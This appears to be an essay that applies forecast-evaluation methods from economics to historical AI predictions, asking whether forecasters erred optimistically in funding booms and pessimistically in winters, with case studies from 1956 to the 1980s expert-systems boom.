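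Errors have cancelled this way in real forecasts. *A New Approach for Evaluating Economic Forecasts* (Sinclair, Stekler and Carnow, 2012) examined an American survey of professional forecasters from 1969 to 2011.

| Quarters | Average growth forecast one quarter ahead | Average actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| All 169 | 2.66% | 2.63% |
| 34 in recession | 0.87% | −1.62% |
| 135 in expansion | 3.11% | 3.70% |

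A standard test for bias over all quarters gave a p-value of 0.986, which is no evidence of bias. When Sinclair and colleagues let the errors differ between recessions and expansions, the p-value fell below 0.001.

Pooling has also hidden opposite errors in AI forecasts, though these errors differed by type of question, not by phase. Prieto analysed a tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019. For each of the 69 questions with a clear answer by June 2023, Prieto checked where the true value fell within the forecasters' range of possible outcomes. The questions as a whole showed no sign of bias, but the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.

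### Testing whether the phase matters

A regression can compare the phases while allowing for other differences between the forecasts:

error = a + b × boom + c × horizon + source + target + noise.

Boom is 1 for a forecast made in a boom and 0 for one made in a winter. Horizon is the time from the forecast to the date it refers to. Source and target are separate adjustments for each kind of forecaster and each kind of event. Without the horizon, source and target terms, a is the average winter error and a + b is the average boom error, so in the example with dates, a is −6 and b is 12. With those terms, b is the difference in average error between boom and winter forecasts that have the same horizon, source and target.

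The bias depends on the phase if b is not zero. The common belief about AI forecasts also requires the average error to be negative in winters and positive in booms. If the average error were +5 years in winters and +8 in booms, b would be +3, but forecasts would be too optimistic on average in both phases. Moving winter forecasts earlier to correct for supposed pessimism would then make them worse.

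Errors usually grow with the forecast horizon. Dovern and Jannsen ran a regression of this kind on 10,677 growth forecasts for 19 advanced economies, made for the years 1990 to 2013. Forecasts for recession years were too high, but the excess shrank by about 0.15 percentage points with each month that passed. An analyst who compared twenty-year AI forecasts from a boom with five-year forecasts from a winter could mistake an effect of the horizon for an effect of the boom.

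Economists often use a related method called a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, after the two economists who introduced it in 1969. They fit a line to past forecasts and outcomes,

actual = β₀ + β₁ × forecast.

If the forecasts are unbiased, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 1, so that on average a forecast of 4% is followed by 4%. A slope below 1 means that bold forecasts tend to be too bold. To find out whether the phase matters, the analyst adds an indicator for it. Sinclair, Joutz and Stekler (2009), in *Can the Fed Predict the State of the Economy?*, did this for growth forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve between 1965 and 2003. One quarter ahead, they found

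actual = 1.92 + 0.55 × forecast − 3.74 × recession.

When the staff forecast 4% growth, actual growth averaged about 4.1% outside recessions and 0.4% during them. In forecasts for the current quarter, the recession term was small and indistinguishable from zero, so the staff seem to have known whether the economy was in recession at the time, but not whether it would be three months later.

In an AI version, an analyst would regress actual benchmark scores on forecast scores and a boom indicator. A negative coefficient on the indicator would mean that a forecast of 70% is followed, on average, by a lower score if it was made in a boom than if it was made in a winter.

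A forecast user usually has the more practical problem of choosing between two methods. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, point out that standard tests compare methods by their average accuracy over the whole past. They propose testing whether anything known today, such as the state of the business cycle, helps predict which method will be more accurate next time.

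The example with dates shows why this can matter. If we again assume that each forecast misses by exactly six years, we can compare the original forecasts with the same forecasts moved six years later.

| Method | Error in boom | Error in winter | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast as made | +6 | −6 | 6 |
| Forecast plus six years | 0 | −12 | 6 |

The later dates are better in every boom and the original dates are better in every winter, but the methods tie over all years, so an average test gives no reason to prefer either. To run the conditional test, the analyst takes the difference between the two methods' losses for each forecast and regresses it on the phase. If the phase predicts the difference, the analyst can use the current phase to pick a method.

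Giacomini and White warn that the test can miss a real difference if the analyst leaves out a relevant indicator, and that irrelevant indicators weaken it. The test also needs long series. Their simulations used 468 months of data, whereas AI has had only two or three funding cycles.

The information must also have been available when the forecaster made the forecast, and some studies of central banks meet this condition. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, divided the bank's forecasts by whether inflation was below or above target at the time. They found that forecasts one and three quarters ahead were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. Earlier research had generally found no bias in the bank's forecasts, even when it allowed for recessions, which statisticians had dated afterwards. The European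 Central Bank's inflation forecasts are also unbiased on average, but Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2024), in *The bias of the ECB's inflation projections*, found them too low when inflation was already high.

In a 2025 version of the study, Granziera and colleagues estimated from the data that "high" began at 1.8%. *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence* (Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2023) develops a general method for finding such thresholds. An analyst of AI forecasts could use it to look for the level of investment at which forecasts begin to overshoot, without choosing among the disputed dates for AI winters. But with so few cycles, the search could easily find a level that fits by chance.

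### When a forecast is made and when it falls due

The boom indicator in the regression is based on when the forecaster made the forecast, whereas the recession indicator in the American growth studies is based on the quarter economists were forecasting. Even honest forecasters could therefore look biased in those studies, as they could in An and colleagues' study of recessions.

A simple model by Dovern and Jannsen helps gauge the size of this effect. Suppose that one quarter in five is in recession, that a recession lowers growth by three points, and that nobody can predict one. The best forecaster takes 0.6 points off every forecast to allow for the risk, and so is 0.6 points too low in normal quarters and 2.4 points too high in recessions. The American survey, in which a fifth of the quarters were in recession, had errors of almost exactly this size. These errors show how opposite biases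 cancel when pooled, but sensible forecasters could have made them, and nobody could have corrected them without knowing when the next recession would start.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulates the same problem. One forecaster used all the available information correctly, and a second added a large constant to each of those forecasts. Over 10,000 cases, the first had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. Among the cases with roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the second did better, with 1.16 against 1.35. Lerch and colleagues recommend against sorting forecasts by what happened later. Sorting them by the forecast itself, or by anything else the forecaster could have known, avoids the problem.

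An analyst should therefore sort AI forecasts by the funding phase in which they were made, though the phase in which they fall due also helps explain the errors. Suppose a researcher in 1985 expected a milestone by 1995, and it came in 2005. The expert-systems boom may have made the researcher too hopeful. Or the forecast may have been reasonable for a field with growing budgets, and the milestone came late because the budgets shrank. The regression counts the error as a boom overshoot in both cases, but the researcher misjudged the technology only in the first.

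Forecasts made in a boom and due in the same boom can separate these explanations, because no funding cut delayed the work. One example is the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of training costs in 2024, which was too low. If forecasts made in a winter and due in the next boom predicted dates that were too late, the forecasters may have been pessimistic about the technology, or they may only have failed to foresee the funding.

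Dovern and Jannsen included indicators in their regression for both when a forecast was made and the period it was for. Economists' growth forecasts for recession years were about 3.4 points too high if made before the recession began, and the error was about 1.4 points smaller if they were made after it began. A similar study of AI forecasts should base the second indicator on the date the forecaster named. The date the event happened is an outcome, so using it would bring back the problem that Lerch and colleagues describe.

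Even with both indicators, an analyst may be unable to separate the effect of a forecast's horizon from the effect of the phase in which it falls due, because the two change together. Most short forecasts made in a boom fall due in the same boom, while most long ones fall due in a later phase. Very long forecasts may also span a winter and another boom, in which case the total funding between the forecast date and the due date may be more informative than the phase at the end.

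### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

As of December 2026, there is no agreement that human-level AI has arrived. A forecast of 2000 was clearly too early, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2060 is too late until the technology arrives. Forecasts like the one for 2060 are censored, meaning that their errors are not yet known.

Suppose that human-level AI will arrive in 2035, and that four people have predicted it for 2000, 2020, 2040 and 2060. Their errors will be +35, +15, −5 and −25 years, an average of +5. In December 2026, only the first two predicted dates have passed. Those errors are at least +26 and +6 years, an average of at least +16. An analyst who uses only these two forecasts will conclude that everyone predicts too early, even though the other two forecasts are too late.

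Censoring can also make booms and winters look different. If researchers in the boom of 1965 expected human-level AI in 20 years and researchers in the slump of 1990 expected it in 50, their target dates would be 1985 and 2040. The boom forecasts are already wrong by at least 41 years. The winter forecasts can't be scored yet, so they drop out of the comparison, although they may also prove too early. The result would seem to confirm the common belief about booms without any evidence on winters.

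Statisticians can use censored forecasts instead of dropping them. The error of each censored forecast is at least today's date minus the forecast date. For a forecast of 2040, the error in December 2026 is at least −14 years. With these limits, the analyst can keep forecasts of late dates in the sample, but cannot tell how far off they are. To estimate that, the analyst has to assume something about when human-level AI will arrive, which is what the forecasters disagree about.

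Selection has the opposite effect for milestones that have already happened. Papernotes' *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a summary of a paper by Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will discover alien life by 2040. The answer is probably yes, because the traveller could not yet know in 2035 that it was no.

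Analysts could score the 2025 expert panel's 2030 forecast about the Millennium Prize problems as early as 2026 only because AI had already succeeded. If the experts expected too much progress on another question with a 2030 deadline, that usually won't be certain until 2030. Scoring every question with a known answer in December 2026 will therefore overrepresent undershoots, the forecasts that expected too little progress. So the same boom can produce apparent overshoots on human-level AI and apparent undershoots on nearer milestones, even if the forecasters were unbiased on both.

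The simplest protection is to score a question only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer came early, but this excludes much of the newest evidence. Forecasts of a quantity on a fixed date, such as the best benchmark score at the end of 2025, avoid most of the trouble because overestimates and underestimates can be identified on the same day. However, these are mostly short-range forecasts. When Prieto scored the Metaculus tournament, 42 of its 111 questions had no clear answer yet, and most of the forecasts he could score were due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

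### Changes in who forecasts, and what they forecast

A change in who makes the recorded forecasts can look like a phase-dependent bias. Suppose company heads' forecasts are always ten years too early and survey respondents' are always two years too late. If company heads make 70% of the recorded forecasts in a boom, the average boom error is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = +6.4 years. If they make only 20% in a winter, the average winter error is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = +0.4 years. The average differs by six years between the two phases, although neither group's error has changed.

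Adjusting for source removes this difference if both kinds of forecaster appear in both phases. In the AI record, they often don't. A regression on the pioneers' 1960s forecasts alone can't show whether the boom made their predicted dates too early or pioneers are always too hopeful.

The events that people forecast also change. Prieto would have found undershoots if the Metaculus tournament had asked only about benchmarks, and overshoots if it had asked only about computing power and numbers of papers. If most questions in a boom were of one kind and most in a winter were of another, an analyst could mistake the resulting difference in errors for an effect of funding.

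The wording of a question alone can shift forecast dates by decades. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Adamczewski reanalysed asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For the milestone of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents asked for a year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for a probability gave only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. If researchers had used one version in a boom and the other in a winter, the difference in wording would have looked like a 20-year change of opinion.

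Dovern and Jannsen found a false pattern of this kind in their own data. In the six months before a recession, growth forecasts for recession years seemed to get worse, from about three points too high to about four. But the forecasts for different months came from different sets of recessions. When they tracked monthly changes in the error for the same country and year, they found that economists had begun to lower their forecasts before the recession, though not nearly enough.

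The equivalent for AI would be to ask the same kinds of people the same question, in the same words, throughout a boom and the winter after it. No such comparison exists for forecasts of human-level AI during the expert-systems boom and its collapse, which fell in the gap between the surveys of 1972 and 2005.

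## Predictions from the first boom and the first winter, 1956 to 1980

Few dated AI forecasts survive from before 1980, so each can be scored individually. Most concern human-level AI or something beyond it, and the errors below are minimums for those forecasts.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Simon's chess prediction was one of four he made for the next ten years in a 1957 lecture written with Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the list. Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and to write music that critics would credit with considerable aesthetic value. His fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The full wording, given by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, adds "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer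 programs" as an alternative form.

The theorem came 29 to 59 years late, depending on what counts as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. A stricter judge could count only the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026. The fourth prediction has not come true, because psychologists still state most of their theories in words. Nobody can score the music prediction, because Simon didn't say which critics he meant. Someone he considered a competent judge had already told him that the music composed by a University of Illinois computer was aesthetically interesting.

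Chess mattered more to these researchers than it would today. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who say the first AI researchers believed that a few principles underlay all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it could only play chess. Simon and his colleagues were therefore also wrong about what a chess champion would prove, a mistake that Simon's 30-year error doesn't measure.

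In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, but Muehlhauser, who prints the surrounding passage, doubts that Simon meant this because the passage is about the jobs people would still hold in 1980. Simon expected employers to automate the tasks in which machines had the greatest advantage and leave people those in which it was smallest, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

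Even in context, the sentence is only partly defensible. People can keep jobs even if machines are better at all of them, as long as the machines are more useful elsewhere. The sentence was wrong by at least 46 years as a claim about technology, although the passage was fairly accurate as a forecast of employment in 1980. The passage is too ambiguous to include in an average.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, gave clearer dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range from 1972 to 1989. By a generous standard, the chatbots of the 2020s might qualify, but they came more than thirty years after that range ended. In 1962 he predicted that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion.

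Good thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. People could educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 his best guess was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had favored eight years earlier.

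Minsky's predictions were vaguer. In 1961 he said machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 and died in 2016, so the deadline has passed if he meant his own lifetime, but he said only that this "may" happen. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 30 years, he expected this by 1997. Some people would say the AI systems of 2026 fit this description, which would make his prediction about 29 years too early.

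### The quotation in Life magazine

Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. The Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". That forecast would have been due by 1978, and its error would be at least 48 years.

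Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. He later told an interviewer that Darrach had made it up. Much else in the article is doubtful. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described watching Shakey roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, look into each room, and fetch a ramp to push a block off a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers at the time, and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. According to a history by Daniel Crevier, Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor.

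These denials come from people whom the article embarrassed. Minsky remembered sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so is from 1981. His opinion in 1970 is unknown, and what he published in 1967 was certainly optimistic. The quotation should be left out because the evidence for it is poor, not because Minsky was known to be cautious. Darrach's claim that unnamed researchers commonly asked for 15 years should be left out for the same reason.

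One forecast in the article can still count, because Darrach made it himself. He wrote that Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. No program earned a master's rating until 1983, so his forecast was about eight years too early.

### What the rest of the field expected

Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI give no opinion on how fast the field would reach human-level AI. He suspects that doubters had less motive to write about it than enthusiasts did. A few doubters did state their views publicly. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that use rules of thumb. He did not expect much in that time from simulated networks of nerve cells unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough. He was right about the networks, which researchers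 did not revive until the 1980s. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

J. C. R. Licklider, the official who started the first funding boom, was also unsure of the timing. In 1960, two years before he took charge of ARPA's new computing office, he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it before machines could manage without people, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". ARPA's spending therefore did not depend, at least at first, on a belief that human-level AI was near.

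The best evidence about the wider profession is the 1972 poll that Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh published in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Of the respondents, 27% expected a computing system to show intelligence at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Michie warned that such predictions had no objective basis and that he could offer only samples of opinion. Little is known about the poll's method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

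The 20-year deadline passed in 1992 and the 50-year deadline in 2022. If human-level AI has not arrived, about 59% of the respondents predicted it too early, and the remaining predictions can't be judged yet. The median respondent chose the middle range and was wrong by at least four years, counting from the end of that range. If the answers within the range were evenly spaced, the median date would be about 2014 and the error at least 12 years.

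| Forecast | Made | Due | Error in years | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | +30 | 4.0 |
| Good, explosion in science | 1962 | 1978 | +48 so far | 4.0 so far |
| Minsky, most of the intellect | 1967 | about 1997 | +29 so far | 2.0 so far |
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | about 1994 | +32 so far | 2.3 so far |
| Median respondent in Michie's poll | 1972 | by 2022 | +4 so far | 1.1 so far |

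The median respondent did far better than the founders. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, written before the 50-year deadline, noted that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. That share has since fallen to 42%, but the respondents' record is still better than that of the famous predictions. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) likewise describes the optimists as a few very early exceptions in a record that otherwise changed little over time.

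Some researchers besides the founders were also optimistic. More than a quarter of Michie's respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, sooner than Good's revised guess of 24 years for his more demanding machine. Michie's poll also came later than most of the founders' forecasts, after a decade and a half of slow progress, so the profession may have been less cautious in 1965. A RAND study from the middle of the boom, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), included AI. But its 82 experts came from various fields and also considered space outposts and weather control, according to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers believed.

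### What the pessimists predicted

If people expect too little from AI when it falls out of favour, the sceptics of this period should have underestimated later progress. Machine translation is the best test, because the sceptics were most confident about it and working systems appeared within a few years.

In 1966 the ALPAC committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It used "machine translation" to mean useful text that no human had edited. The committee gave no date, so its forecast has no signed error. Four years later the US Air Force began using a system called Systran to translate Russian technical documents. The European Commission bought a version in 1976, and in 1977 a Canadian system called METEO started translating weather forecasts from English into French.

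METEO worked because weather forecasts use a small vocabulary and many stock phrases. Systran's output was rough, and the Commission's translators had to correct it. Good unedited translation of general text was still decades away, so ALPAC was right about quality, but it was too pessimistic about how useful rough translation could be. Shannon judged this better in 1963, when he wrote that computers already translated well enough for a reader to get the general idea, and that the step to first-rate translation was formidable.

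Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the report that the British government acted on, doubted that there would be translation programs "versatile enough to be commercially valuable". Within four years, the European Commission was paying for one. His doubt is the closest any of the sceptics' forecasts came to a clear undershoot, though he gave no date and the Commission's program was not very versatile, since people had to correct its output. Michie, an AI enthusiast, was hardly more positive about the record. He called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" and thought translation programs would need to understand what a text was about. Lighthill also considered handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", but banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques by the late 1990s.

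Lighthill's broader argument was that programs that solve problems by trying combinations of facts or moves face what he called the combinatorial explosion. The number of combinations grows so quickly with the program's store of knowledge that faster computers help only a little. Programs had succeeded where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, such as the structure of chemical compounds, but general methods had failed. Lighthill reported that people who had studied this work generally thought it unrealistic to expect general learning systems with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, a dated forecast that proved correct.

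The optimists of 1972 did worse. Lighthill quoted letters from "able and respected scientists" who wrote that the possibilities for the 1980s included "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base", and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. They offered these as possibilities, not firm predictions, but neither came true on time. Some researchers were evidently still hopeful just before British funding collapsed.

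Lighthill also forecast how AI research would develop over the next 25 years. He divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. According to the *Lighthill report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, he expected the first to become ordinary engineering, the second to join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers to abandon the third. By 1997 companies were using AI techniques in ordinary software, but researchers had not abandoned robots. That year NASA landed a small rover on Mars and robot teams played the first RoboCup football tournament. Lighthill underestimated robotics, although his forecast was as much about researchers' choices as about what machines could do.

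The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more sweeping claim in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for RAND. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and argued that digital computers could be programmed for only two. The other two depend on human abilities that he thought programs left out: awareness at the edge of attention, a sense of what is essential, and tolerance of ambiguity. He argued that progress on those two kinds would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing prototype.

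Taken literally, this prediction underestimated progress, though it gave no date. Today's language systems run on digital computers, even if their neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain. Evidence against Dreyfus came sooner in chess. Seymour Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which appears on Daily Papert, attacked his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess, and the chess program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself in 1967.

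Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus more favorably. He thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s, and that his criticism of those methods was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. For the thirty years after 1965, Dreyfus's views on general intelligence were more accurate than Simon's or Good's, despite his mistakes about chess.

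In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Other AI researchers, including Michie and Papert, later joined McCarthy's side. The bet was the clearest test of a pessimist because, unlike most forecasts of the time, it had specific terms and a deadline, and both sides had money at stake. Levy won it in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, although he lost one game. No program beat him in a match until Deep Thought did in 1989, 11 years after the AI researchers' deadline.

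### Why so few forecasts come from the winter

None of these pessimists was writing at the low point of a general funding winter. Dreyfus, ALPAC and Levy made their forecasts during the first boom, and Lighthill finished his report in July 1972, before the British cuts. The cuts that followed therefore cannot explain their pessimism. Similarly, much of the founders' optimism came before ARPA's large grants, including Simon's forecasts, Good's first guess and Minsky's 1961 remark. The grants cannot have caused that early optimism, although the hope of attracting money might have.

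McCarthy made his best-known forecast in 1977, when he told a reporter that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take "five to 500 years". He was already giving the same range in private by April 1972, so it was not simply a reaction to the cuts. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If Moravec was right, McCarthy became much less certain, but not exactly pessimistic. His 1977 range runs from 1982 to 2477. Nothing since has contradicted it, but it would have been little use for planning.

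Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. Some may also have kept quiet to protect their funding. In June 1972 ten researchers and industry figures, including Michie, met at Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. Participants said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, argues that this was disingenuous and that threats to funding were part of the motive. If so, pressure on budgets may make researchers say less about the future instead of making gloomier predictions, a difference that a collection of published forecasts would not reveal.

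The first cycle therefore supports only half of the common belief that forecasters are too optimistic in booms and too pessimistic in winters. Several prominent founders predicted advances decades too early, though the profession as a whole was far more cautious by 1972. There is no comparable evidence that forecasters in the winter were too pessimistic. For human-level AI there could hardly be any yet, because it is too early to check forecasts of dates after 2026.

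Forecasts of nearer milestones would be a fairer test of pessimism in the 1970s than any of the famous statements about human-level AI, and some exist from the start of the British winter. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports AI experts' estimates of when hypothetical products would reach the prototype stage and when they would go on sale. Researchers could compare those dates with the products' actual arrival.

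## Predictions from the expert-systems boom and the quiet years, 1980 to 2011

Most forecasters in the 1980s boom predicted useful products, chiefly expert systems, rather than human-level AI. Muehlhauser found little sign that people expected machines to match humans soon. A 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether a breakthrough was near, but then described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Forecasts from this boom are easier to score than those from the first, because governments promised specific machines by specific dates.

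### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* describes the promised computers as "closer to people" in how they communicated and handled knowledge. In a 1983 book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck predicted that the project would largely succeed and that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it made a similar effort.

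In October 1989 the project's leaders showed a machine to American scientists. The project had originally aimed to build a computer that could think, talk and respond to voice commands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). The machine did not talk, and the leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had expected. The project's managing director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said the main goal was now parallel processing, in which many processors share the work on one problem, and called progress on it very satisfactory.

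One of the project's original targets was a machine with 1,000 processors. The machine on show had 16, and the Japanese said they had another with 64 that was too heavy to ship. By the end of the project in 1992, its largest machine had 512, about half the target.

The project also received less money than the multibillion-dollar effort that the Los Angeles Times described. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers. The smaller budget may explain the missing processors, but probably not the failure to build a computer that could converse freely, since nobody else had built one by 1992 either.

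Later accounts are more favorable to the project. Tokyo Weekender counts 382 patents and mentions a committee that credited the project with a massive advance in parallel processing. According to Watkins's summary of a 1992 New York Times report, the project also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. These benefits were real but were not what the project had forecast, and its forecast of thinking and talking machines was clearly too optimistic.

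### Strategic Computing

The American programme left better evidence because DARPA published dated targets at the start, in its October 1983 plan, *New-Generation Computing Technology*. Roland describes what became of the targets for speech and vision, and the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes what became of those for the self-driving vehicle.

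| Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, whoever is speaking | 1992 | Working by mid-1993 |
| Drive on roads at 10 km/h | 1985 | Reached in 1986 |
| Drive on roads at 80 km/h | 1990 | Reached in 1991, by a separate system |
| Drive cross-country at 5 km/h | 1987 | 3.5 to 5 km/h in trials from August 1987 |
| Drive cross-country at 10 km/h | 1989 | Not reached in the vehicle programme |
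| Carry out visual reconnaissance in a changing environment | 1992 | Dropped from the plan in 1987 |

Roland judges that speech recognition and work on understanding written English both exceeded the numerical targets in DARPA's plan. DARPA had stopped funding speech recognition seven years before the plan because progress seemed too slow.

Expert systems, the most fashionable branch, did much worse. In 1983 a typical system had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA hoped for general-purpose software that could run 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second, and paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop it, but neither succeeded. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, gave the goal as 10,000 rules or more. When he revised the article for the 1992 edition, he made no prediction about speed.

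The same agency therefore expected too little from speech and language and too much from vision and expert systems during the same boom. One reason is that faster computers helped some branches more than others. Speech researchers could combine the faster machines with statistical methods and ideas from linguistics, while vision researchers could process images but had no algorithms that could interpret them as quickly and accurately as a person.

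Funding cuts were not the main reason for the failures. DARPA had estimated a cost of $600 million for the first five years, or $120 million a year. It spent $1.0 billion over ten years, an average of $100 million a year, which was not much less than planned. But budgets tightened in 1986 and 1987, and the expert-systems contractors were among those who lost later funding.

Judged by the vehicle's speed alone, DARPA's forecast looks better than it was. The plan described a vehicle that would cross up to 50 km of open country on a reconnaissance mission, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. In the trials, the engineers chose routes free of obstacles that were too small for the sensors to detect, and the vehicle completed about 75% of its runs. On roads, it needed daylight and dry conditions.

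ALVINN, a neural network from Carnegie Mellon that learned to steer from examples of a person driving, passed 80 km/h in 1991. DARPA had expected the vehicle to navigate with an expert system of about 6,500 rules. It was nearly right about when the vehicle would reach that speed, but the method came from an unfashionable branch of the field.

### What companies expected to sell

A textbook cited by Muehlhauser estimates that the AI industry was worth billions of dollars by 1988. According to Roland, the US Department of Commerce put the world market for AI systems at only about $900 million in 1994. The figures may not be comparable, because the earlier one includes robots and specialised hardware. Even so, a forecaster who extended the growth of the 1980s would have greatly overestimated the later market.

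Promoters also exaggerated what the products would do. Some imagined that medical specialists would pool their knowledge in a program that could diagnose better than any doctor. A second Fortune article, from 1984, made the better forecast, calling such developments "years and years away" and predicting that few systems would routinely outperform experts. The historian Daniel Crevier later wrote that, to real experts, the systems were little more than "sophisticated reminding lists".

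Even an expert system that served only as a list of reminders could be worth paying for. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year. Promoters overestimated how intelligent the systems would become and how widely they would spread, but they were right that companies could profit from them.

### The 1984 panel

Many experienced researchers did not share the optimism. Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" during a panel on whether customers expected too much. According to the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he said there was "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. He wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

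The panelists disagreed about future funding. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail, but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. He was right for four years, until federal spending on AI peaked in 1988. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who worked on DEC's order-checking system, expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying, but many companies closed their AI groups.

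Roger Schank of Yale came closest to a correct prediction. He said that large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and that when those groups disappointed, executives would complain to the top of the Pentagon. The groups did disappoint, but according to Roland, the decisive push at DARPA came from inside the agency. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, gave each AI contractor fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding.

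Schank also assessed one of his own forecasts. In 1974 a colleague told him that he was promising too much, and he replied that he could do it all in ten years. In 1984 he said that he had not done it and that even fifty years might be too few. If he meant programs that understand ordinary stories, which he worked on in the 1970s, they arrived in the early 2020s. On that reading, his 1974 forecast was about forty years too early, and his 1984 remark was too pessimistic by roughly ten. He was therefore too optimistic in the first year of the supposed 1970s winter and too pessimistic near the peak of a boom, the opposite of the common belief.

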